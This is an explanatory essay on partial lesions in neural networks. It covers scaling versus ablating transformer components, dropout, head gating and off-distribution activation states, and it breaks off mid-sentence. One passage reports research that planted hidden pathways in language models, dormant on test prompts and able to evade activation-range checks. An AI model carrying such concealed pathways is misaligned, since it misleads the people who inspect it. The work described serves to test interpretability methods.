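# Partial Lesions of Neural Networks: Are the States Between Intact and Ablated Meaningful?

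## Components, ablations and partial lesions

A partial lesion of a neural network is an intervention that weakens one part of the network without removing it. The experimenter might keep half of the part's output, or a tenth, or blend the output with a substitute value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often remove a part entirely to see what stops working. They call this ablation, and it resembles lesion studies in neuroscience. A partial lesion is trivial to compute, but it is much less clear what we can infer about the network from the result, because the network may never enter the partly weakened state by itself.

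Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Many use GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019.

### A running sum

A transformer language model takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), which starts as an embedding that encodes the token and its position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds the results of its computation to them. The running total at each position, called the residual stream, does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

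Two kinds of components write to the model's residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time and consist of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and an MLP block. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual formula for attention, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and summing the outputs. An experimenter can therefore scale down one head's vector without changing the other terms in that layer's sum.

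The additive picture is exact only until the network normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. This happens before each layer reads the stream and again before the final scores. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned weights; GPT-2's layer norm also subtracts the mean first. In a stream with only two entries, (3, 4), where one component wrote the 3 and another wrote the 4, the root mean square is 3.54, so the next layer reads (0.85, 1.13), ignoring the learned weights. Deleting the second component changes the stream to (3, 0) and lowers the root mean square to 2.12, so the next layer reads (1.41, 0). The first entry has grown by two thirds, although the component that wrote it is unchanged. In a real stream, which sums well over a hundred contributions,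 one component usually shifts the scale far less than this.

From here on, a component is any part of a network whose output an experimenter can overwrite. It can be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, or a direction in activation space (a fixed line along which one measures how far a vector extends). A component's activation is its output on a given input. This output is a single number for a neuron and a vector for an attention head.

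### Mary, John and the logit difference

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the indirect object, Mary. They built the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains.

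They measured success with logits, the raw scores that the network assigns to candidate tokens and then converts to probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

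The choice of measure matters more for partial lesions than for complete ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference because, normalization aside, each vector that a component adds to the residual stream contributes additively to it. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If a component's effect on the logit difference shrinks linearly as one scales the component down, its effect on probability would therefore follow a curve, and accuracy could change suddenly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference also has a weakness, since it can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell.

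Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of these, which they call name movers, mainly handle the last step, writing the remaining name into the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At the final position, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and they copy whatever they attend to. In a direct test of copying, the input name was among the five top-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the right answer's score.

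### Replacing an activation

Activation patching is the basic tool for establishing that a component matters for a behaviour. It overwrites an activation in one run of the network with the activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. The network continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change. If the output does not change, according to *PatchLens*, the relevant information was elsewhere.

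That second inference can fail when two components must both carry the Eiffel Tower signal before the answer changes. Patching either one alone then leaves the answer as "Rome", even though both carry the information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this result for components that combine like an AND gate.

The second prompt also affects what a patch tests. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, while those from "Il Colosseo è dentro" keep the landmark and change the language.

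An ablation replaces a component's activation with a reference value meant to remove the component's contribution. Three reference values are standard. Suppose a neuron's activations on a dataset of three prompts are 6, 5 and 1, and the network is now running on the first prompt.

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, so the 6 becomes 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average over a dataset, so the 6 becomes 4.
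- Resampling ablation replaces it with the activation from another input, so the 6 becomes 1 if the draw falls on the third prompt.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. Later layers may depend on the component's usual output, much as they would on a constant. Replacing the output with its mean or a resampled value is more selective. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these replacements delete the information that varies across the dataset and keep what is constant.

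What a mean ablation removes depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates as their task sentences, but with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. Every task sentence repeats a name, so a mean over those sentences would have preserved that information.

### The path between intact and ablated

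A partial lesion needs one more number, the scaling factor α. It runs from 0 (ablated) to 1 (intact) and picks a point on the straight line between the reference value and the natural activation:

activation at α = (1 − α) × reference value + α × natural activation

The set of all these points is the ablation path. For the neuron above, α = 0.5 gives 3 with zero as the reference value, 5 with the mean and 3.5 with the resampled 1. With zero as the reference, the formula reduces to multiplying the activation by α, like turning down a volume knob. (The phrase "partial ablation" has another meaning in Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, where it covers replacement values that may still depend on the current input. A partial ablation in their sense can be a complete replacement.)

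The formula is common, though the people who use it often have little interest in intermediate values of α. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a gate that they set only to 1 or 0. But they ranked heads for removal by the absolute value of the derivative of the network's error with respect to that gate, averaged over inputs. This derivative measures how the error changes when α drops slightly below 1, which is a very small partial lesion.

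Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, explicitly define a path between the intact and ablated states. They use a mask between 0 and 1 to mix a component's activation on a clean prompt with its activation on a corrupted one. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) does the same for the connections between components. Both methods are used to find a small set of parts that suffices for a task, and they need a continuous mask because gradient-based search improves a solution by small steps. Haider and colleagues round every mask to 0 or 1 at the end, so no partial lesions remain in the final circuit, but the network's behavior under partial lesions guided the search.

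### What is odd about the middle

A full ablation tests one state of the network, while a partial lesion can produce a continuum of states, and training may have covered none of them. Training tunes a network's weights on the states that arise when every component writes at full strength. GPT-2 small is a partial exception because its training used dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero at each step. But zeroing scattered numbers is different from scaling a whole head's output to 0.4 of its full strength. The 7-billion-parameter model in McGrath and colleagues' experiments was trained without dropout.

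Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that all such experiments assume the states an intervention creates are realistic for the network. Researchers often leave this assumption untested. The paper tests three common kinds of intervention and finds that each one moves the network's internal states away from their natural distribution. It adds that this alone does not make the experiments' conclusions wrong.

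A state is off-distribution if it is unlike those the network produces on natural inputs. The term can apply to a single value, to the joint state, or to the downstream computation. If the neuron's 6 is replaced with 5, the new value is ordinary by itself, but the combination of that 5 with other activations from a different prompt may never occur on natural inputs. The downstream computation may then also differ from anything natural inputs produce. Li and Janson describe how a replacement that conflicts with what the untouched components still carry can make later activations incoherent, and the network was never trained to behave sensibly on such activations.

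How unusual a midpoint is depends on the component as well as the formula. If a neuron only ever outputs 0 or 6, an output of 3 is unnatural. For a name mover head, a blend can be fairly ordinary, because the head's output is an attention-weighted average of what it reads at each position. When it splits its attention evenly between two names, it already writes something close to half of each. In both cases the network still returns a logit difference, which doesn't show whether the state that produced it is natural.

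In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that every conventional ablation is itself a point on a continuous axis, at a position that depends on the data. They therefore object to treating the endpoints as safe and only the middle as suspect. On the toy neuron's path from 1 (the resampled value) to 6 (the natural one), the mean of 4 sits at α = 0.6, so a "full" mean ablation is a rather mild partial lesion by that measure. Zero sits at α = −0.2, beyond the end of the path. With vectors, the three reference values may not lie on one line, so the comparison is less neat, but "fully ablated" still means fully replaced by some particular value.

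### Why anyone wants the points in between

One reason to use partial lesions is that they show how a component's effect changes with its strength. Suppose ablating either of two components reduces the logit difference from 3.6 to 0. Scaling the first component to half strength reduces the logit difference to 1.8. Scaling the second to half strength leaves it at 3.5, and it collapses only when the scaling factor α falls below 0.3. Full ablation gives both components the same score, even though the first contributes in proportion to its strength and the second has a threshold.

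Compensation is a more pressing reason, and the name movers are the best-known case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated, an instance of self-repair. They classed the eight with the largest effect as backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the same three heads changed the logit difference by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate effects.

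Ahmad and colleagues point out that deleting the name movers cannot show whether the backups switched on when the name movers disappeared or had been responding in proportion to the name movers' output all along, because a deletion is a single point. The two accounts differ only at intermediate values of α. As α falls, a backup that switches on should stay constant until some value and then rise, while a proportional one should change steadily from the start.

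The remaining reason for using partial lesions is to divide credit among components. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. Ablating one has no effect because the other suffices, so one-at-a-time ablation gives each a score of zero, and the scores sum to 0 instead of 3. If the network needs both components, ablating either one removes the full 3, and the scores sum to 6. Path methods, which add up gradients along a path between the ablated and intact states, give shares that sum to the correct total. But they compute those shares from partial lesions, so any doubt about whether the intermediate states are meaningful also applies to the shares.

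## Four ways to remove half of a component

"Half removed" can describe at least four interventions, and they can give four different results on the same component.

- Scaling sets the activation to ½ × reference value + ½ × natural activation, the point α = 0.5 on the ablation path. The network runs once, with the component in a state between the two endpoints.
- Random removal leaves the component intact on half of the runs, ablates it on the other half and averages the outputs. The network only ever runs with the component intact or ablated, and the "half" exists only in the average.
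- Removing parts ablates half of the pieces that make up the component, such as 1,536 of the 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks. Each neuron is fully on or fully off, but the block's total output is usually neither its natural output nor its reference value.
- Input blending averages the embeddings of the clean prompt with those of a second prompt or a neutral baseline, feeds the result to the network and lets the component compute its own activation. That activation need not lie on the ablation path. All the other components receive blended input too, unless the experimenter copies only this component's activation into a run on the clean prompt.

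Suppose a component's activation h is 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and a later layer computes y = ReLU(2h − 1), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Then y is 1 with the component intact and 0 without it. Scaling the component by half sets h to 0.5, which makes y 0. Random removal makes y 1 on half of the runs and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5.

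The effects of the other two interventions depend on how the component produces h. Suppose h is the sum of two neurons that write 0.8 and 0.2. Removing the smaller one leaves y at 0.6, while removing the larger one brings it to 0. For input blending, suppose instead that the component computes h = min(1, 2x) from an input x, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the baseline. At x = 0.5, h is already 1, so y stays at 1.

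| Intervention | Values of h in the runs | Result for y |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random removal | 1 and 0 | 0.5 on average |
| Removing one of two neurons | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.6 or 0 |
| Input blending | 1 | 1 |

### Which half?

Removing part of a component requires choosing which part to remove. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes mean ablations of between 1% and 20% of a model's attention heads, selected using rankings of their role in learning from examples in the prompt, with randomly chosen sets of heads for comparison. There are a huge number of ways to remove 20% of the heads, and the ranking determines which one is used.

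The parts removed must also be actual components of the network. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examines a natural way to program the removal of a head, which is to overwrite a slice of the attention block's output with zeros. This doesn't remove any single head, because the block's output matrix has already mixed the heads' results together. Scaling a whole block avoids this problem, because halving a vector before a matrix multiplication gives the same result as halving it afterwards.

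### Scaling, random removal and curvature

On a plot of the output against α, scaling to one half gives the height of the curve at α = 0.5, while random removal gives the midpoint of the straight line between the curve's two ends. If the response is linear, the curve is that straight line, so the two interventions give the same result.

If the response is not linear, the gap at the halfway point between the curve and the straight line joining its ends measures how much the curve bends. If the second derivative is a constant c, the line is c/8 above the curve at that point. For other shapes, the gap is a weighted sum of the second derivative along the path, with the largest weight in the middle and none at the ends. The ReLU example bends only at the middle, and its gap of 0.5 is the largest possible for a response that rises from 0 to 1 without falling.

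A gap of zero at one half does not prove that the response is linear, because an S-shaped response that jumps from 0 to 1 around the middle also passes through 0.5 at α = 0.5. Testing another dose distinguishes the two. For the S-shaped response, keeping the component on a quarter of the runs gives an average of 0.25, while scaling it to α = 0.25 gives almost 0.

For GPT-2 small's name mover heads, halving the outputs gives a similar result to switching all the heads off together at random half the time. Gong and colleagues scaled the heads' outputs towards zero in steps of a quarter. The logit difference was 2.583 with the heads intact, 2.441 at α = 0.5 and 2.357 at α = 0. Random switching would give an average of 2.470, which is 0.029 above the scaled result, or about an eighth of the heads' total effect. The first half of the scaling caused 63% of the total drop.

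### Owen's multilinear extension

When several components are removed at random, each can have its own probability of staying intact. The general form of this method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. In these games, each player is either in or out. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended them to points inside a cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each player.

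To apply this to a network, treat the components as players. Let v(S) be the output, such as the logit difference, when the components in the set S are intact and all others are ablated. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the extension as a sum over every possible set S:

f(x) = Σ v(S) × (product of xⱼ for each j in S) × (product of 1 − xⱼ for each j not in S)

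The two products give the probability of drawing exactly the set S if each component j independently stays intact with probability xⱼ. So f(x) is the average output over all-or-none lesions drawn this way. A coordinate of 0.5 means that the component is fully on in half of the draws and fully off in the rest. At the corners of the cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1, f equals v.

In the earlier example, either of two components is enough for a logit difference of 3. With both probabilities at one half, three of the four equally likely draws give 3 and one gives 0, so f is 2.25. If both components are needed, only one draw gives 3, and f is 0.75. The four corner values determine these averages but not the effect of scaling. For example, if each component writes 3 and a later layer caps the total at 3, scaling both to half strength still gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

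The extension is linear in each coordinate while the others stay fixed. If the network's response to scaling is also linear in each component, scaling and independent random removal agree everywhere, even when the response to scaling all components together is curved. For example, suppose the output is 3 × h₁ × h₂ and both activations start at 1. Halving both gives 0.75, and so does the average over independent random removal, but keeping or removing both on a single coin toss gives an average of 1.5. A joint dose-response curve can therefore bend because components interact, even if the output is linear in each one. The gap of 0.029 for the name movers could arise this way, since the heads were all scaled together.

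GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and thus about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of intact heads, so in practice one has to sample them. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, do this for a network's input features. They keep each feature with probability q, set the rest to zero, and measure how the output changes when they restore one feature. They repeat this for values of q from 0 to 1. Averaging the changes over q gives the feature's Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that using only q = 1/2, so that every other feature is kept half the time, gives a different measure of credit called the Banzhaf value.

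Liu and colleagues point out that such independent draws nearly always keep close to the expected number of neurons. If each of 3,072 neurons stays on with probability one half, almost every draw keeps between 1,450 and 1,620 of them. Tossing a coin for each neuron is therefore nearly the same as removing a random half of the block's neurons and averaging over the choices, but very different from tossing one coin for the whole block.

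Whether removing a random half of the neurons also resembles scaling depends on the vectors the neurons add to the block's output. If these vectors have the same direction and similar lengths, the remaining half add up to nearly half of the block's output. But if the vectors are mutually perpendicular, the difference between the remaining neurons' total and the halved output is typically as long as the halved output itself.

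### All-or-none lesions can be unnatural too

Random removal can produce joint states that are off-distribution, even though each component is either intact or ablated and never in between. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads stays on with probability one half, a typical draw silences about 72 of them at once, which does not happen when the intact model processes ordinary text.

Even ablating one component can have this problem. Li and Janson distinguish the damage from deleting a component's information from the damage done by a misleading replacement value, which they call spoofing. They searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage, reasoning that every constant deletes the same information. On the task with Mary and John, the loss from this constant was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation for the median component. By that estimate, most of the damage from zero ablation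 is spoofing. An average over zero ablations includes this damage in every term where a component is off. An intermediate value can be more natural than zero. If a neuron's output normally stays between 4 and 6, halving an output of 5 gives 2.5, which is closer to the normal range than 0 is.

I therefore don't think naturalness is a reason to prefer random removal. Its advantage is that each term in the average is an ordinary ablation, which an experimenter can run and inspect separately. The average requires no assumption about intermediate activations, whereas scaling a component can trigger behaviour seen in neither the intact nor the fully ablated network.

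### Dropout's weight-scaling rule

Dropout relies on scaling as a cheap substitute for random removal. Zeroing random units during training discourages them from depending too closely on one another. The ideal prediction afterwards would be an average over all possible selections, but there are far too many to run. Practitioners instead run one network with every unit on and multiply each unit's outgoing weights by p, the probability that training kept the unit. This is the weight-scaling rule. (Many implementations instead enlarge the surviving units during training, which has the same effect.)

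In *Dropout with Expectation-Linear Regularization*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016) call the difference between the true average and the scaled network the inference gap. The gap is zero if every layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. *Understanding dropout* explains that this is because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, and the same rule holds for products of independent random variables. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) reports that in networks without ReLUs, the average over 1,000 random selections closely matched the scaled network.

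For nonlinear networks, Ma and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap. The bound depends on the error each layer introduces, the variation that dropout causes, and how strongly the layers amplify changes. As the network gets deeper, the bound levels off if a layer's maximum amplification times p is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

The match also depends on what one averages. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, explain that for a network whose only nonlinearity is the final conversion to probabilities, scaling gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled to sum to 1, which is equivalent to averaging logits. For example, if the logit difference between two candidate answers is 4 with a component and 0 without it, the average difference is 2, which corresponds to a probability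 of 0.88. Averaging the two probabilities, 0.98 and 0.50, gives 0.74. Scaling can therefore match random removal on the logit difference but not on the probability.

Warde-Farley and colleagues also tested the rule where it is only approximate, in ReLU networks with 20 hidden units, which are small enough to run all 2²⁰ (about a million) selections. Across seven classification tasks with 50 networks each, the scaled network's error rate never differed significantly from that of the exact geometric mean. This is encouraging for scaling, but error rates don't reflect changes in the output that leave the chosen class the same. These networks were also trained with dropout, so the result is little evidence about scaling a head in a transformer trained without it.

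Training with dropout exposes a network to some lesioned states, because every step runs it with units missing. This covers missing units in general much better than particular combinations of them. Warde-Farley and colleagues note that the vast majority of sub-networks typically never receive a training step, and benefit only because they share weights with the sub-networks that do.

During dropout training, each unit was either off or at full strength, so the scaled network used afterwards is itself a partial lesion, in a state that never occurred in training. It still works well, which means that fractional states can be harmless in a network trained only on all-or-none ones, at least for the units that dropout switched on and off.

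### Gates that settle between open and closed

Some methods let an optimizer choose the scaling factors. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 before the output matrix mixes the heads. The model's weights stay frozen while the optimizer adjusts all the gates together so that the model predicts the text of a task as well as possible. The optimizer moves through scaled states with zero as the reference value, usually with many heads at different fractions at once.

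A gate near 1 is ambiguous, since the head may be useful or the optimizer may have had no reason to close it. Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates twice from a shared starting point. One fit adds a slight pressure towards 1 and yields a value G⁺ for each head, and the other adds a slight pressure towards 0 and yields G⁻. They then read the pair of values as follows:

- A head that stays open under pressure to close is facilitating, with a score of G⁻.
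- A head that stays closed under pressure to open is interfering, with a score of 1 − G⁺.
- A head that follows the pressure both ways is irrelevant, with a score of G⁺ × (1 − G⁻).

The final gate values are evidence about a head's role, but a gate of 0.6 does not mean that the head does 60% of a job. Suppose the model predicts best with a head's gate at 0.6, and both fits settle there. The head then scores 0.6 for facilitating, 0.4 for interfering and 0.24 for irrelevant. Nam and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5 in their counts, so they would count this head as facilitating, even though turning it down from full strength improved the predictions.

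To check the scores, Nam and colleagues set heads to exactly 0 or 1 and compared the log-probability of the right text. Removing facilitating heads lowered it, removing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it. These all-or-none tests support the labels. But the remaining heads kept their fitted G⁺ values, so some of them could still have been partially lesioned.

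The gates also depend on one another. In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits with different random seeds. On the syntax task, fewer than 2% counted as facilitating in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head's gate describes its role in combination with the other heads left open in the same fit.

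Li and Janson see a different problem with optimizing scaling factors directly, which is that the search can find the best strength for a connection rather than whether to keep it. They instead optimize the probability that each connection stays intact, which is the same construction as Owen's extension. Their method still uses partial lesions to estimate the gradients, because the effect of completely removing one connection equals the average slope of the output over α from 0 to 1. For a connection with a probability of one half, a quarter of the draws use a fractional α. By the end of training, nearly all the probabilities have moved close to 0 or 1.

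## How far intermediate states lie from natural ones

Suppose two neurons, A and B, always have equal outputs on natural inputs, anywhere from 0 to 6. On a prompt where both output 6, an experimenter scales A to half strength. A now outputs 3, as it often does on other prompts, but the pair (3, 6) never occurs naturally. The effect on the rest of the network depends on how later neurons use the pair. A later neuron that computes ReLU(B − A − 1) outputs 0 on every natural input but 2 after the lesion, so the lesion activates a neuron that no natural input activates. If that neuron instead computes ReLU(B − A − 4), it still outputs 0 and the later layers run as usual.

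The three senses of "off-distribution" can therefore give different answers. Here A's activation is ordinary, the joint state is not, and the downstream computation depends on a threshold. A larger lesion can also produce a more natural state than a smaller one. For example, scaling both neurons to half strength gives (3, 3), which natural inputs produce.

Single activations are the easiest to check, because this requires only knowing each neuron's usual range. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, constructed an example that this check misses. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained language models. The pathways do nothing on any of the test prompts but can change the answer after an intervention. In one version, a pathway pushes on 128 neurons but clips each one to its natural range, so every neuron passes the check even though the combination is unnatural.

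Measuring how far the joint state has moved doesn't show what happens downstream either, so distance alone can't separate harmless divergence from the pernicious kind. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", Liu and Chen tried to identify which of the interventions that produced the intended answer had worked through a planted pathway. They measured each intervention's distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. Both measures did worse than guessing in every model. When one intervention of each kind was picked at random, the pathway-dependent one had the larger distance only 21% to 46% of the time, so these interventions tended to lie closer to natural states than the others did.

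The natural states also have no sharp boundary around them. A model has only countably many possible prompts, so the states they produce are scattered points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces exactly. Even a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's state at one token position almost surely fails to do so at the next. By the same counting argument, nearly every partial lesion and most ordinary ablations would probably also produce states that match no prompt's state exactly. It is more useful to compare how far an intervention moves a state with how far natural states lie from one another.

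### Mixing the coordinates of natural states

The problem with A and B is general. Grant and colleagues consider a coordinate patch, which takes some entries of a vector from one natural state and the rest from another. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first entry from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc. This is the worst case. If the experimenter draws both states uniformly from the disc, about 9.5% of patches land outside it.

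Grant and colleagues then prove which sets of natural states are safe from every such patch. The proof builds an arbitrary state one entry at a time:

1. For each coordinate, choose any value that occurs in at least one natural state.
2. Start from a natural state that has the chosen first value.
3. Patch in the second value from a natural state that has it, then the third, and so on.
4. The result has exactly the chosen values. If no patch ever leaves the set, this final state belongs to the set too.

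Since the values could be chosen freely, a safe set must contain every combination of values that occur separately. If the set is also convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the natural states form a ball, a tilted ellipse or the diagonal line containing A and B, some pair of them has a mixture outside the set. The proof doesn't show how often mixtures fall outside or how far.

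If natural states filled a convex region, a half-strength patch would land at most half as far outside it as the full patch. This is because the half-strength state lies midway between a natural state and the fully patched one, and along that line the distance from a convex region grows at most in proportion to the patch's strength. In the disc example, the half-strength state is (r/2, r), which is 12% too far out, compared with 41% for the full patch. There would then be more reason to distrust complete ablation than the states in the middle.

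The three interventions that Grant and colleagues found to move states away from their natural distribution were all at full strength, in Llama models:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of features
- swapping learned directions between prompts

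The main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. A comparison between natural states served as the baseline. In a small synthetic network, swapping learned directions gave a distance of 0.032. Training the swap to land near natural states reduced the distance to 0.007, and the swap still produced the intended output more than 99% of the time. Most of the original distance was therefore unnecessary for the intervention's effect.

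### A thin shell in 100 dimensions

Natural states need not fill a convex region. Even the standard Gaussian, a simple model of a high-dimensional cloud, has a typical region with a hollow middle. Each coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With 100 coordinates, the squared distance from the centre is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about 10, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all points therefore lie in a thin shell far from the centre.

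Moving halfway to the mean halves every coordinate, which reduces the state's distance from the centre to 5. About one natural point in 10¹⁵ lies that close. Moving halfway to an independent sample averages two random numbers in each coordinate, which halves the variance and reduces the distance to about 7.1. About seven natural points in a million lie within that distance.

Both midpoints are atypical, even though the density is higher there. The density at radius 5 is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the density at radius 10, but the volume within radius 5 is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume within radius 10. Scoring states by density would therefore make these midpoints appear more natural than real data. The midpoints would also pass a check that flags only states unusually far from the mean. They would pass a check of individual activations too, because each coordinate has an ordinary value near 0.

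The whole path looks different for the two reference values:

| Scaling factor α | Radius, blending with the mean | Radius, blending with another sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

States are least typical at full ablation on the path to the mean, and in the middle of the path to another sample, because both ends of that path are natural. Near α = 0.9, both paths are still within about 1.4 standard deviations of the usual radius, so a mild lesion is hard to tell from natural variation.

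These figures apply when the lesion covers the whole vector. Halving one coordinate out of 100 lowers the squared radius by 0.75 on average, which is small compared with the squared radius's natural standard deviation of about 14. Replacing some coordinates with those of another sample leaves the distribution unchanged, because the result is another draw from the same Gaussian. If the coordinates depend on one another, such a patch can combine values that don't naturally occur together. Blending whole vectors moves the state off the shell even when the coordinates are independent.

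### How real activations depart from this model

Real activations are not centred on zero. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports how much activations at the same position in Gemma 3, a Google language model, vary across 3,000 trials. For the middle 90% of pairs, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was between 0.997 and 1.000, and the ratio of lengths was between 0.90 and 1.11. In the Gaussian model, two samples would have a cosine similarity near 0. The natural states in Gemma 3 therefore cluster tightly far from the origin and share a large component. Halving an entire activation vector gives a length ratio of 0.5, far outside the natural range.

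Blending two of these vectors hardly changes their length or direction. The midpoint of two equally long vectors is always closer in angle to each of them than they are to each other, so cosine similarity cannot show that the midpoint is unusual. But the shell calculation can still apply to each state's deviation from the mean. If two deviations are equally long and perpendicular, the midpoint of the two states is only 0.71 times as far from the mean as they are, even when its cosine similarity with both is above 0.999.

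Small differences in direction can also have large effects on a network's output. In one patching experiment from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, the activations at two neighbouring token positions each had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their clean counterparts before patching. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the other restored none.

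The number of directions in which activations vary matters more than the length of the vector. If all the variation were in ten equally important directions, about 11% of natural points would lie at least as close to the mean as the typical midpoint between two samples, so that midpoint would be fairly ordinary. A point halfway between a typical sample and the mean would still be unusual, with just under 1% of natural points at least as close to the mean.

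Many researchers model natural activations as lying on or near a manifold, a curve or curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes using a diffusion model, a type of generative model also used to produce images, to learn this shape and keep steered activations near natural ones. If natural states lie on a curve or curved surface, a straight ablation path can leave it, even in two dimensions.

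### Halfway from Monday to Thursday

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51° apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its direction is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it resembles neither, because it is 0.81 from each, almost as far as Monday is from Tuesday (0.87). It is 1.22 from Saturday, the farthest day.

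How far a blend lies from the circle depends on which two inputs the experimenter pairs. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is near the centre, which is the mean of all seven days, so this blend removes most of the information about the day, as a mean ablation would, even though both inputs are natural. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, close to the circle.

Language models contain such a loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 and averaged the activations for questions with the same answer. The averages for the days of the week lay in order around a loop, as did those for the months. The averages for letters and ages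 formed open curves.

For each task, they fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then compared the straight line from one answer's average to another's, such as from Tuesday to Friday, with the path along the curve. The straight line has the form of an ablation path, with one answer's average as the natural activation and the other's as the reference value. At each of 50 points along each path, they replaced the activation with the value at that point, ran the rest of the model and averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts.

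On the curve, probability passed through the days in order. On the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day or other valid answer. To measure this, they fitted another curve through the model's natural output distributions and added up each path's distances from it. Lower totals mean more natural outputs:

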